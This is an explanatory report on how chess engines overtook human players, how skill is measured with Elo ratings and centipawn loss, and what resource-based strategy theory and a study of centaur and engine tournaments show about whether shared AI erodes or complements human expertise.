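# Does AI Replace or Complement Human Skill in Competition? The Evidence from Chess

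## How engines overtook human players, and how skill is measured

A chess engine is a computer program that evaluates positions and picks moves. The strongest engines have outplayed every human for about twenty years, and anyone with a phone or laptop can now run one for free. People still play one another for money, titles and fun, and many of them study with engines. Tournament organisers and websites keep the moves and results of a huge number of these games. Economists, management scholars and psychologists therefore use chess to study whether a machine far better than the experts, once available to all of them, replaces their skill or makes some kinds of skill more valuable.

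### From Mac Hack to Stockfish

A computer first won a game in a human tournament in 1967, when Mac Hack VI, a program by the MIT student Richard Greenblatt, beat an average tournament player in Massachusetts. A year later, the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 but lost 4–0 to the computer Deep Thought in 1989. Deep Thought had already become the first computer to beat a grandmaster (the highest title in chess) in a tournament.

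Programs overtook human players over several years, passing the typical strong player well before the best ones. From 1986 to 1997, the Aegon tournaments in The Hague fielded equal numbers of people and programs and paired people only with programs. People won 84–60 in 1992, the two sides tied at 114 points each in 1994, and programs won 162½–137½ in 1996. The programs gained ground even though the early events had drawn mostly local players and the later ones included masters and grandmasters. A human still had the best individual score in every year except 1990.

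In May 1997, IBM's purpose-built supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½. Kasparov had won their first match 4–2 the year before. He complained that he had seen none of the machine's recent games, while IBM's team could study hundreds of his, and IBM declined a rematch. Six games are weak evidence of which player was stronger, and results over the next few years were more even. Vladimir Kramnik, Kasparov's successor as champion, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches against programs in 2003.

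Those later opponents ran on computers that anyone could buy, and within three years engines were clearly stronger than the best human players. In 2005 a specialised machine, Hydra, beat Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, 5½–½. On 21 November 2005 Ruslan Ponomariov beat the program Fritz in the last known human win against a top engine under normal tournament conditions. Kramnik lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz in late 2006. He won no games, and in one he overlooked a checkmate on the next move. No world champion has played a major match against an engine since.

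Much of the later improvement came from better software. In 2009 a program running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. Today a grandmaster needs a large head start to compete with an engine. When David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 in 2020, Komodo started every game without one of its knights.

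### What an engine does

An engine starts from the position on the board and builds a tree of every legal move, every reply to each of those moves, and so on, down to some depth. It scores the position at the end of each branch, then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose the move that is best for it. Scores are measured in pawns, the least valuable piece. A score of +1.00 means that White's advantage is worth about one extra pawn, and −1.00 means the same for Black.

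Suppose White can choose between moves A and B. After A, Black has two replies, which lead to positions worth +0.1 and +0.5 to White. Black will choose the first, so A is worth +0.1. The program then turns to B, and the first reply it examines leaves White at −1.2. It can drop B without checking the other replies, since none of them could make B better than A. Skipping branches in this way saves a lot of computation without changing the final choice. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) describes the procedure for Stockfish 8, a free engine from the 2010s, and puts the speed of such programs at 10 to 100 million positions a second on an ordinary computer.

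People wrote the rules that engines of that generation used to evaluate the end positions. These rules covered the number of pieces, the safety of the king, how freely the pieces could move, and the pawn structure. In 2017, Google's AlphaZero replaced them with a neural network that had learned by playing against itself, though it still searched. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey of 84 groups of recent chess studies, treats AlphaZero as the standard example of a system that uses both learned evaluation and explicit search to make a decision. Google never released AlphaZero, but the idea spread, and Stockfish now uses a neural network too. Stockfish 19 came out on 5 September 2026, again as a free download, and Stockfish (2026) reports a gain of up to 44 rating points over version 18.

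### Ratings

The rating system takes its name from the Hungarian-born physicist Arpad Elo. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers gives the score that one should expect against the other:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Ra is the player's rating, Rb is the opponent's, and E is the player's expected score per game, with a win worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, a 100-point lead gives 0.64, and a 400-point lead gives 0.91. Every additional 400 points of lead multiplies the ratio of the player's expected score to the opponent's by ten.

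After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant, 10 for elite players. A player rated 2,800 who draws with one rated 2,700 scores 0.5 against an expected score of 0.64, and so loses 1.4 points. A player must reach 2,500 at some point to become a grandmaster.

A human rated 2,882 is 759 points below an engine rated 3,641. Since 10^(759/400) is about 79, the human's expected score is about 1/80, or 0.0125 points per game, which comes to 12.5 points over 1,000 games. The rating difference alone does not determine how many of those points come from wins and how many from draws, which count for half a point each. The human could score 12.5 points with 25 draws and 975 losses, or with 5 wins, 15 draws and 980 losses.

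The gap is wider now. Magnus Carlsen led the December 2026 list of FIDE, the international chess federation, with 2,804 points, his lowest rating since November 2010, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Volunteers rate engines by running them against each other on standard hardware. One group, CEGT, rated Stockfish 17.1 at about 3,683 in 2025, and another, CCRL (2026), rated the same version at 3,792 on its fast-game list in May. Those ratings are roughly 880 to 990 points above Carlsen's, which gives him an expected score of three to six points in 1,000 games. Stockfish has had two new versions since then.

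The exact gap between human and engine ratings is unreliable, though, because the ratings come from different pools. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every engine on the list would leave predictions for games between engines unchanged but increase the apparent gap to Carlsen by 500. Only games between humans and engines could establish the gap, and top players now hardly ever play top engines on equal terms. Ratings also vary between lists from the same organisation. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), Stockfish 18 is rated 4,093 for Chess960, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order, and 3,829 for a variant with milder shuffling. CCRL warned in an older notice that its slow-game and fast-game lists were "not comparable to each other". Engines are undoubtedly far stronger than people, but there is no firm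 answer to whether the gap is 800 points or 1,000.

### Grading single moves

A rating needs many games and reflects only their results, but engines can also grade each move. The usual measure is centipawn loss, which is how much worse a move is than the engine's best move, in hundredths of a pawn. Strittmatter and colleagues give an example in which Black's best move, a knight move, would have left White ahead by 0.95 of a pawn. Black instead captured with the queen, after which the engine put White's lead at 1.14. The capture was therefore worse by 0.19 of a pawn, or 19 centipawns. A player's centipawn loss can be averaged over a game or a career, and lower is better.

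Outside simple endgames and forced sequences, no engine can prove which move is best. To grade human moves, an engine only has to be better than the players by enough that its own mistakes average out over thousands of moves. Strittmatter and colleagues used Stockfish 8 with a limit on its search, which lowered its estimated rating from about 3,300 to 3,150. Carlsen was rated 2,872 at the time.

Average loss has weaknesses as a measure of skill. Strong players memorise their opening moves, often from engine analysis, so a low loss in the opening may reflect memory more than judgement. Strittmatter and colleagues therefore leave out each player's first fifteen moves. Average loss also depends on how difficult the positions are. A player who steers every game into quiet positions, where good moves are easy to find, will have a lower average loss than an equally strong player who seeks complications.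 To correct for this, the same researchers took more than 100,000 moves from about 2,000 professional games and had a weakened Stockfish, roughly as strong as the players at about 2,700 points, choose a move in each position. This let them compare each player's move with that of a similarly strong machine. The two moves were equally good in 60 per cent of cases when evaluated by the full-strength engine.

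Players who were already ahead tended to do worse than this benchmark, either because they were careless or because they sensibly chose safer moves. A player who takes a safe route from a nine-pawn advantage to a seven-pawn advantage loses 200 centipawns but is no less likely to win. Centipawn loss does not distinguish this caution from carelessness. A good move also does not show how the player found it. The player may have calculated it, recognised a familiar pattern or remembered it, and Ciancarini and Pareschi make this point against much of the literature they survey.

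### Conventional, centaur and engine chess

Chess competitions differ in how much help they allow. In conventional chess, one human plays another, and the rules ban engines during the game. This format includes the world championship, club matches and nearly everything else the public thinks of as chess.

In centaur chess, or advanced chess, two humans play each other and may each consult engines during the game. Kasparov introduced it in June 1998 in León, Spain, where he drew a six-game match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov. Each player had an hour per game and a computer running the engine Fritz 5. Typically, a player forms a plan, enters a few candidate moves, checks them for blunders and compares the engine's evaluations. The player makes the final decision on every move, and must choose on other grounds when the engine rates two moves as equal. Later "freestyle" events allowed teams and any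 mix of people and engines, and amateurs won a famous one in 2005.

In engine chess, programs choose all the moves. People still compete, but by selecting an engine, tuning its settings and supervising it. Centaur chess can differ little from this in practice, because a centaur player who accepts the engine's first choice on every move is effectively playing engine chess.

### Four comparisons

The claim that AI "helps" chess players can mean several things, and studies with seemingly conflicting results have often made different comparisons. Augmentation means that a person does better with AI than without it. Synergy means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. In modern chess the engine is always the stronger of the two, so the pair has to do better than the engine alone. Studies of competitive advantage compare people who all have AI, to see whether differences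 between them still decide who wins. Studies of learning compare a person's unaided play before and after training with AI.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Three players each play 100 games against the same opponents under each condition, and the table shows their points.

| Player | Alone, before training | With an engine | Engine alone | Alone, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
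| Ana | 60 | 88 | 90 | 60 |
| Ben | 30 | 80 | 90 | 40 |
| Cleo | 40 | 93 | 90 | 35 |

All three players gain a great deal from the engine, so all three show augmentation. Only Cleo achieves synergy. Ana and Ben would score higher if they let the engine play alone, presumably because they overrule it at the wrong moments. Ana still outscores Ben when both have help, so differences between players can decide the standings even when neither improves on the engine's play. Cleo is much weaker than Ana without help but finishes above her with it, so Cleo's advantage comes from something other than traditional chess skill. Over the training period, Cleo's unaided play has declined, and only Ben, the worst of the three at working with an engine, has learned anything. If all three simply copied the engine's moves, each would score 90, so augmentation would still be large but nobody would have a competitive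 advantage.

Evidence for one of these claims therefore does not establish another. Ciancarini and Pareschi make this point about augmentation and synergy, and they found that only seven of their 84 groups of studies evaluated synergy. The effect of engines on learning is also hard to establish, because people choose whether to train with them, and the keen players who do might have improved anyway.

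Elo ratings measure players' strength relative to one another, so they can show that one player is gaining on another, but they would not change if every player improved by the same amount. Centipawn loss compares players' moves with an engine's evaluation and can detect a general improvement, as long as the researcher uses the same engine and settings throughout. It works badly for centaur games. If the grading engine is the one the players consulted, a low loss mainly shows that they followed its suggestions, and a player who found a better move than the engine's would appear to have made a mistake. Testing whether a player and an engine together are stronger than the engine alone requires a clearly stronger grading engine, or game results for the pair and for the engine alone against the same opponents.

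## What theories of competitive advantage predict when everyone has the same AI

The central question of strategic management, according to Argyres and Zenger in *Oliver Williamson and the strategic theory of the firm*, is why some firms outperform others year after year. One influential answer, the resource-based view, holds that lasting competitive advantage comes from resources, such as patents, brands or skills, that are valuable, rare and hard to copy or replace. If every chess player can download the same superhuman engine, this theory supports two opposite predictions. The engine could wipe out the advantage of chess expertise, or it could raise the value of whatever scarce human skill players combine with it.

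### What makes an advantage last

*Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage* (Barney, 1991) assumes that firms hold different resources and that these differences persist. *Development of the resource-based view of the firm* (Lockett et al., 2009) summarises Barney's four tests of whether a resource can sustain an advantage. The resource must be valuable, meaning that it helps the firm exploit opportunities or fend off threats, and it must be rare. Rivals must also be unable to imitate it or find a substitute for it. A resource that passes only the first two tests gives an advantage until rivals catch up.

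Before engines, a grandmaster's skill passed all four tests. It won games, few people had it, it took years to acquire, and nothing else could do the same job. An engine is also valuable, but it is neither rare nor hard to imitate, because an opponent can install the same program in a few minutes.

Barney had earlier approached the problem through prices in *Strategic Factor Markets* (1986), which considers the markets where firms buy what they need to carry out a strategy. If every firm knows that a piece of software will earn $100,000 for any firm that owns it, competing buyers will bid the price up to about $100,000, and the winner will gain almost nothing. A firm can profit if it buys while others underestimate the software's value, so Barney traces unusual profits to better expectations or to luck. He thinks firms are more likely to form better expectations by studying their own skills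 than by studying the market, which their rivals can study just as well.

A free engine is an unusual case for this argument because it costs far less than it is worth. Every player does better with it than without it. But two opponents share one point per game, so the average score cannot rise when everyone adopts the engine, and no player gains a lead from a program the opponent also has. Chess skill also differs from software in that a player cannot buy someone else's. A company may have to pay a skilled employee most of what the skill is worth, whereas a chess player keeps the results of his or her own skill.

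### The case for substitution

Substitution occurs when a new resource does the job of an old one, so that the old one no longer gives an advantage. Peteraf and Bergen (2003), in *Scanning dynamic competitive landscapes*, argue that the function a resource performs has to be rare, whatever kind of resource performs it. Good moves are plentiful once a phone can produce them, even though grandmasters may be as scarce as ever. Peteraf and Bergen also conclude that substitutes can prevent an advantage from arising, as well as cut short an existing one. On this reasoning, someone who spends ten years reaching grandmaster strength to win events that allow engines would have no edge even at their first such event.

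Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, explain why AI should be an unusually powerful substitute for human expertise. Human expertise is specific to a field, so a chess grandmaster who wanted to replace a cardiologist would have to train almost from scratch. People also can't spend the same hours on two jobs. Earlier research on substitution therefore mostly considered rivals from neighbouring fields. But AI can enter many unrelated fields, and each additional copy costs almost nothing.

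The same researchers point out that making a decision involves setting the objective, choosing the data, exercising judgement and acting, as well as predicting outcomes. These other tasks could leave people a good deal to do in business, but much less in chess, where the rules fix the objective and both players can see the whole position. Substitution should therefore go further in chess than in most work, and a finding that engines displace chess skill would be weaker evidence about managers, for example, than it first appears.

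### The case for complementation

Complementation means combining two resources so that more of one makes the other more valuable. Economists have a precise condition for this, called supermodularity. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, state it as follows:

f(x) + f(y) ≤ f(x ∧ y) + f(x ∨ y)

Here x and y are two bundles of inputs, and f gives the result that each bundle produces. The bundle x ∧ y contains the smaller amount of each input found in x and y, and x ∨ y contains the larger amount of each. Let x be skill at handling engines without an engine, and let y be an engine without that skill. Then x ∧ y contains neither and x ∨ y contains both. Rearranging the inequality gives:

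f(both) − f(engine only) ≥ f(skill only) − f(neither)

The skill must add at least as much when the player has an engine as when the player does not. If both inputs vary smoothly, the condition becomes ∂²f/∂a∂b ≥ 0, where a and b are the amounts of the two inputs. This means the benefit of a little more a must not fall as b rises. Each input can still have diminishing returns, since the condition concerns only the interaction between them.

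Complementarity alone does not give anyone an advantage, because if every player has both the engine and the skill, they all get the same benefit. Krakowski and colleagues therefore adopt a stricter requirement from *Capabilities, Transaction Costs, and Firm Boundaries* (Argyres and Zenger, 2012). The two resources must be "uniquely complementary", which Krakowski and colleagues take to mean that they reinforce each other and come from unrelated fields. When two resources are closely related, many competitors will already have both or can easily get them. An unusual combination is scarcer, so its advantage should last longer.

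This also changes Barney's argument about prices. *Strategic factor markets: Bargaining, scarcity, and resource complementarity*, a working paper, extends his theory to buyers who differ in how well they can use the same resource. Suppose the software from the earlier example is worth $100,000 to one firm, because of skills its staff already have, but only $70,000 to every other firm. The others will stop bidding at $70,000, so the first firm can pay slightly more and keep nearly $30,000, even though everyone has correct expectations. If the software is free, the firm with the better-matched skills still gets more out of it.

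Krakowski and colleagues write that people might supply the complementary skill either by dividing the work with the machine, as in engine chess, or by working on the same task, as in centaur chess. They also cite a warning by other management researchers that human and machine abilities may interfere with each other. A player who overrules good engine moves is one example.

The theory alone cannot settle which effect will be larger. Krakowski and colleagues call its predictions "inconclusive" and pose open questions instead of the usual hypotheses. The editors' introduction to the same journal issue, *Renewing the resource-based view*, lists AI among the new contexts that resource-based research should study.

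### A contest between two players with the same engine

The Elo formula can illustrate both predictions with invented ratings. In conventional chess, the 400-point difference between players rated 2,400 and 2,000 gives them expected scores of 0.91 and 0.09. If both instead play every move that a 3,200-rated engine recommends, each in effect has a rating of 3,200 and an expected score of 0.50. The stronger player's advantage disappears, as the substitution argument predicts. If both switched to a 3,600-rated engine, the difference between them would still be zero. If only one switched, that player's expected score would rise to 0.91, but only until the opponent switched too.

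Suppose next that the weaker player uses the engine better, which gives them a 50-point rating advantage. Their expected score becomes 0.57 and the former favourite's falls to 0.43. The rating gap is the same if both play worse than the engine alone, with one losing 20 points by overruling it and the other losing 70.

Both calculations assume that a player's own chess skill adds nothing once the engine is running. To relax this, let a player's strength with the engine be

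S = 3,200 + w(R − 2,000) + h

where R is the player's conventional rating, h is skill at handling engines in rating points, and w is the share of any difference in conventional ratings that survives. The stronger player's lead is then 400w when the two handle the engine equally well, and 400w − 50 when the weaker player has the 50-point edge. The table gives the stronger player's expected score.

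| Share of the 400-point lead that survives (w) | Equal handling | Weaker player handles the engine better by 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| −10% | 0.44 | 0.37 |

The favourite changes at w = 12.5 per cent, where the part of the lead that remains is 50 points. Above that figure, the better chess player is still the favourite despite handling the engine worse. The last row covers the possibility that expertise does harm, perhaps because strong players trust their own judgement too much and overrule the engine too often. An empirical study therefore has to estimate both how much conventional skill still matters and how much players differ in handling engines.

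Handling skill meets the supermodularity condition, and so complements the engine, because it is worth nothing without an engine and 50 points with one. Conventional skill still helps but fails the condition, because with w at 10 per cent the 400-point lead shrinks to 40 points when both players have engines. The same engine can therefore substitute for one human skill and complement another, so both predictions can hold in the same tournament.

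Whether conventional skill complements the engine also depends on how one measures the result. Milgrom and Roberts note that changing the scale can change whether a function is supermodular, and they mention a patent-race model that fails the condition with ordinary payoffs but meets it with their logarithms. Suppose f is the expected score against an opponent who plays at 3,200. Without an engine, raising a player from 2,000 to 2,400 lifts the expected score only from 0.001 to 0.010, because the player loses nearly every game either way. With an engine, and w still at 10 per cent, it lifts the score from 0.50 to 0.56. The gain is larger with the engine, so by this measure conventional skill complements it, even though the stronger player's expected score against the weaker one has fallen from 0.91 to 0.56. AI can therefore "complement" expertise in this sense while experts lose much of their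 competitive advantage.

Complementarity may also fade as engines improve. Handling skill might be worth 50 points with a 3,200-rated engine and only 10 with a 3,700-rated one, which makes fewer mistakes for a person to catch. Going from no engine to the weaker one would then satisfy the condition for complementarity, but upgrading to the stronger one would violate it. Handling skill would also stop giving an advantage if everyone learned it, so the complementation argument holds only while the skill is both useful and scarce.

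### The risk of circular reasoning

Critics have long questioned whether evidence could contradict the resource-based view. Priem and Butler (2001), in *Is the resource-based view a useful perspective for strategic management research?*, focused on its claim that valuable and rare resources give a firm a competitive advantage. If "valuable" means improving a firm's results, and "competitive advantage" means getting good results that rivals do not get, the claim is true by definition. They also complained that the theory's supporters assumed stable product markets and avoided the question of what makes a resource valuable.

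Suppose a centaur chess player with a modest rating keeps winning, and a researcher explains this by a special talent for working with engines. If the only evidence of the talent is that the player wins, the explanation is circular and would fit any winner equally well.

Barney (2001) replied in an article with the same title, to which he added the word "Yes". He called the direct criticisms unfounded but accepted that they reminded researchers of some important requirements. On circularity, he argued that rewording a theory until it becomes true by definition proves little, and that a theory should be judged by whether researchers can measure its terms separately and test specific claims about them. Priem and Butler repeated the charge in *Tautology in the resource-based view* (2001) and explored a point on which Barney agreed with them, that the value of a resource depends on something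 outside the theory.

Barney's defence holds only for studies that measure the resource separately from the success it is meant to explain. Finding what successful competitors have in common is not enough. Levitas and Chi (2002) made a similar point in *Rethinking Rouse and Daellenbach's Rethinking* about a five-step method that two other scholars had proposed for resource-based research. They thought the method could help researchers identify possible sources of advantage but not test them.

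In chess, conventional playing skill is fairly easy to measure separately from the results it is meant to explain. Conventional ratings come from games without engines, so researchers can test whether they predict results in games with engines. Skill at handling an engine is harder to measure separately. Krakowski and colleagues use a player's earlier results in centaur or engine chess. This avoids the simplest circular reasoning, since past winners might not win again, but it cannot show why they won. They might have better judgement about when to overrule the engine, or just faster computers. A direct test of handling skill would be more informative, such as how often a player's moves improve on the engine's choice when the player overrules it.

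The resource-based view can explain why a valuable skill gives a lasting advantage, but it cannot predict which skills the rules, or customers, will reward. Chess organisers determine whether unaided skill is valuable by choosing whether to ban engines. Memorised openings are worth a lot in ordinary chess but almost nothing in Chess960.

### Whether AI itself can be a lasting advantage

Strategy researchers, Barney again among them, are now having much the same argument about companies. In *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, Wingate, Burns and Barney (2025) apply the theory's tests to AI and conclude that it is valuable but neither unique to any firm nor hard to imitate. They argue that larger budgets bring diminishing improvements and that small models soon match older large ones. Models with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), they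 say, perform as well as earlier ones with 70 billion. Knowledge also spreads to rivals as researchers publish their algorithms and engineers change jobs. They consider proprietary data perhaps the best protection, but expect it to weaken as models learn to do more with less data.

Wingate and colleagues give the example of start-ups offering AI therapists. The start-ups all build on similar models, so their therapists perform about equally well. The company that wins in the long run will have something else, such as partnerships that bring in patients. Wingate and colleagues use the term "residual heterogeneity" for the differences that remain after AI has evened out the others. In the chess model, the shared engine's rating cancels out and only the differences between players affect the score.

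They also argue that people will remain the source of those differences because AI recombines patterns in its training data and is poor at going beyond them. This claim is weaker, because its description of what language models cannot do is already out of date, and AlphaZero had learned chess from its own games years earlier, with no human style to copy. The argument about shared technology does not depend on this claim, since two firms with the same AI get no advantage over each other from it, however creative it is.

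*Leading AI labs have no 'moat' except access to capital* (Nolan, 2025) reports the view of the technology analyst Benedict Evans that the leading AI models are becoming commodities. He thought the labs' only "moat", or lasting advantage that protects profits, was the money to keep building. Wingate and colleagues agree about the models but expect capital to matter less as hardware spreads. If Evans is right, a few labs could keep rivals out while their customers all bought much the same product and gained no advantage over one another.

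The consulting firm McKinsey, in *From AI table stakes to AI advantage* (2026), agrees that rivals can copy tools but is more hopeful that the firms using them can gain lasting advantages. In its study of banks, use of mobile apps rose between 2018 and 2022 without leaders pulling further ahead of laggards. The gap grew where banks built digital tools and AI into every stage of dealing with a customer, and those banks also earned better returns for shareholders. Well-run banks may be better at both integration and earning returns, so the comparison does not establish that one caused the other. McKinsey also points to Amazon, whose advertising business made $68 billion in revenue in 2025 with the help of shopping data that competitors lack. Here AI complements a scarce resource, the data, by making it more valuable. Wingate and colleagues could still doubt that this advantage will last, because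 they expect rivals to need less and less data to do the same thing.

A deeper disagreement is about which competitors will come out ahead. Wingate and colleagues say that the qualities that have always distinguished great companies will continue to do so despite AI. Under unique complementarity, the people whose skills pair well with AI may not be the ones who used to win. Krakowski and colleagues could look for such a reversal directly because some chess players have competed both with and without engines.

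## How the same players did in tournaments with and without engines

Krakowski and colleagues followed 112 chess players through conventional, centaur and engine tournaments. A player's Elo rating strongly predicted results in conventional games but hardly predicted them in centaur games. But players who had done well in earlier centaur games tended to keep winning them. Engine chess may follow the same pattern, but the study has too few engine games to be sure.

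### The players and their games

In 2017 the researchers collected records of all official centaur and engine tournaments up to then from three organisers' databases. They identified the people behind online aliases and kept only FIDE members. They then added every official conventional game these players had played between 2000 and 2017. The sample covers 3,281 tournaments and players from 39 national federations. Its centaur records start in 2005, so they exclude Kasparov's 1998 match in León.

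The players' average Elo rating was just over 1,800, close to the average for all FIDE players, while their engines averaged 3,155. Most were competent tournament players but far weaker than the engines they used.

Following the same people across formats helps separate the effect of engines from differences between people. Comparing grandmasters in conventional events with programmers in centaur events could not do this. The players chose which events to enter, though, so the study is not an experiment.

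The main analysis covers 4,929 conventional games, 905 centaur games and 122 engine games. It uses multinomial logistic regression, which estimates how each variable changes the odds of a win compared with a draw, and of a loss compared with a draw. For wins, the equation has the form

ln(P(win) / P(draw)) = a + b × Elo + other terms

where b is the effect of one Elo point. The other terms include the opponent's Elo rating, the colour of the player's pieces, the player's age and federation, the time limit, and the year. A second equation does the same for losses.

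The researchers also graded moves with Stockfish 10, which came out too late for the players to have used it. They counted only the moves that were unusually close to the engine's ideal or unusually far below it, rather than averaging centipawn loss.

| | Conventional | Centaur | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the main analysis | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Games drawn | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Average length, counting each side's moves separately | 80 | 100 | 140 |
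| Change in chance of winning with 183 more Elo points | +22 percentage points | Close to zero | Too uncertain to say |
| Change in chance of losing with 183 more Elo points | −16 percentage points | About −2 percentage points | Too uncertain to say |

### Elo ratings lost most of their predictive power

In conventional games, b was 0.0048 for wins and −0.0040 for losses. A player with 183 more Elo points, one standard deviation in the sample, had 2.4 times the odds of winning rather than drawing and about half the odds of losing rather than drawing.

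In the conventional games, White had on average a 35 per cent chance of winning, a 39 per cent chance of drawing and a 26 per cent chance of losing. For a player with those chances, 183 more Elo points would change them to about 62, 29 and 9 per cent. Averaged over all the conventional games, 183 points added 22 percentage points to the chance of winning and took 16 off the chance of losing. These effects are smaller because extra strength matters less in games where one player is already the clear favourite.

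In centaur games, b for wins fell to 0.0001, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = .80, the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no real effect). The 905 games are enough to make this result informative, because the published figures imply that the true effect was probably no more than a quarter of the effect in conventional chess.

Players with higher Elo ratings were still somewhat less likely to lose (p = .037). Krakowski and colleagues call this effect negligible and put it at 0.01 per cent. That figure appears to be per Elo point, which would mean that a rating 183 points higher lowered the risk of losing by about two percentage points. The effect looks stronger in the 499 centaur games for which the analysis also included the engine's rating. In those games, a rating 183 points higher cut the odds of losing rather than drawing by about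 a quarter (p = .0085).

Players rated 183 Elo points higher scored about 19 more points per 100 conventional games, but only one or two more per 100 centaur games. In the earlier illustration of two players with the same engine, w was the share of a rating lead that survived. These results suggest that w is roughly 5 to 10 per cent. Chess skill lost most of its competitive advantage in centaur events, though it may still have helped a little.

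The evidence from engine games is much weaker. The estimate of b for wins was −0.0208 (p = .60), with an implied 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.10 to +0.06. Taken literally, the estimate would mean that strong chess players did much worse, but the interval extends to a positive effect twelve times as large as the one in conventional chess. Because 77 per cent of engine games were drawn, only about 28 of the 122 in the sample had a winner.

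The researchers repeated the analysis on random samples of conventional and centaur games as small as the engine sample to check whether sample size had affected their findings. The results barely changed, apart from a loss of statistical power. This suggests that 122 conventional games are enough to reveal a large Elo effect, but it does not make the estimate for engine games more precise.

A non-significant result can mean either that there is no effect or that the data are too limited to show one. To distinguish the two, Krakowski and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. They report factors above 20, and in some cases above 150, favouring the hypothesis that Elo and engine strength have no meaningful effect in centaur and engine chess.

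However, a Bayes factor depends on which effect sizes are compared with zero. In the engine games, the published estimate for wins is about 1.07 times as probable if Elo has no effect as it is if Elo matters exactly as much as in conventional chess, so those games give almost no reason to prefer either hypothesis. The factor can be much higher only if the alternative includes far larger effects, which even 122 games can rule out. For centaur games, the same comparison overwhelmingly favours no effect.

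Frequent draws can't explain why Elo mattered so little in centaur chess. They leave less room for differences between players to affect results, but about 46 per cent of centaur games had a winner, and earlier success in centaur chess did have an effect in the same 905 games.

Other measures also suggest that engines made players more alike. In comparisons of the same player's games across formats, the odds of a draw were 2.9 times as high in centaur chess as in conventional chess, and 5.2 times as high in engine chess. Unusually bad moves were 16 per cent as frequent in centaur games as in conventional ones. Unusually good moves also fell, to 42 per cent of the conventional rate, perhaps because opponents made fewer mistakes to punish.

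### Engine strength did not predict results either

A centaur player whose engine had a higher rating was no more likely to win (p = .85) and no less likely to lose (p = .84). Which program the player used, its programming language, its vendor, and whether it was free or commercial also made no measurable difference.

A weak engine could still put a player at a disadvantage, since rating lists show that stronger engines beat weaker ones. But centaur players could all get strong programs, either free or for about $60, so their engines may have differed too little in strength for the analysis to detect an effect. The published analysis also includes the rating of the player's own engine but not the opponent's. An engine rated 3,200 has an expected score of 0.50 against an equally rated engine and 0.85 against one rated 2,900, so its own rating is a poor guide to the result.

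The finding supports a narrower claim, which the resource-based view predicts, that the engines players chose gave them no detectable advantage over one another. Krakowski and colleagues add that even a technical breakthrough gave an advantage only briefly. Within months of AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish, players could use Leela Chess Zero, a free program built on the same idea.

### Earlier success with engines predicted later success

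If neither chess strength nor engine strength decided centaur games, something else about the players might have. Krakowski and colleagues call this human–machine capability and measure it by a player's earlier results, with separate scores for centaur and engine chess. An increase of one standard deviation (19.6 units on their scale) raised the chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percentage points (p = .0001) but had no clear effect on the chance of losing.

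Differences between people therefore still mattered when everyone had an engine, but less. A one-standard-deviation increase in the new capability raised the chance of winning by about a third as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in Elo did in conventional chess.

In engine chess, players with better records lost less often (p = .035) but did not win more often. The article's figures for the size of this effect are inconsistent. It reports that an increase of one standard deviation lowered the chance of losing by 8.4 per cent, but it also gives an average effect of −0.037 per unit. With a standard deviation of 19.6, that would be a fall of 73 percentage points, which is impossible because only 23 per cent of engine games had a loser. An effect of −0.0043 would give 8.4 per cent, so the printed figure may be a typing error. The figures would also agree if the capability score for engine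 chess had its own standard deviation of about 2.3.

Even without this problem, the engine result would be fragile. The analysis runs eight tests (two capability scores against wins and losses in two formats), and a p value of .035 is not very surprising among eight. The centaur result, with a p value of .0001, is much harder to attribute to chance.

Players' records in engine chess did not predict their results in centaur chess, or vice versa. If both reflected a general talent for working with machines, each should predict the other to some extent. But the data include engine tournaments only from 2014 to 2016, so the study had little chance of detecting such a link.

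Past results cannot show what makes someone good with engines. The researchers tested one possible explanation, experience, by accounting for the number of centaur and engine games each person had played. Their findings hardly changed, and the number of games did not itself predict players' results.

Krakowski and colleagues also tried a measure that does not depend on winning: how many different engines a player had used in earlier tournaments. Players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. They count this as support, and it helps answer the charge of circularity. But the original score predicted more wins in centaur chess and did not predict fewer losses, so the two measures imply different effects of the skill. Players who have tried many engines may also be keener or have more time for the hobby.

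In engine chess, players with higher capability scores tended to have stronger engines (a correlation of 0.67) and to have played more engine games (0.80). Once the analysis included engine strength, the capability score no longer had a significant effect. The researchers attribute this to the smaller sample, because engine ratings were available for only 74 games. In those games, the effect was not significant even without engine strength in the model. Their explanation is reasonable, but 74 games are too few to separate the effect of skill from that of having a better engine.

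The researchers suggest that good players of engine chess choose and tune their programs to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, and build better databases of openings. They took these examples from online forums and tournament reports rather than observing the skill directly, and found no source that explained exactly how people add value. Competitors have good reason to keep their settings secret. Secrecy would also make the skill hard to copy, which is a condition for a lasting advantage under the resource-based view.

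### Were strong chess players worse with engines?

Krakowski and colleagues describe the new capabilities as "unrelated, or even negatively related" to traditional chess skill. In centaur chess, they found no significant relationship between a player's Elo rating and capability score (p = .34), and a Bayes factor above 3 was moderate evidence that none exists. In engine chess, players with higher Elo ratings tended to have lower scores, but this result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .063) and came from only 84 games.

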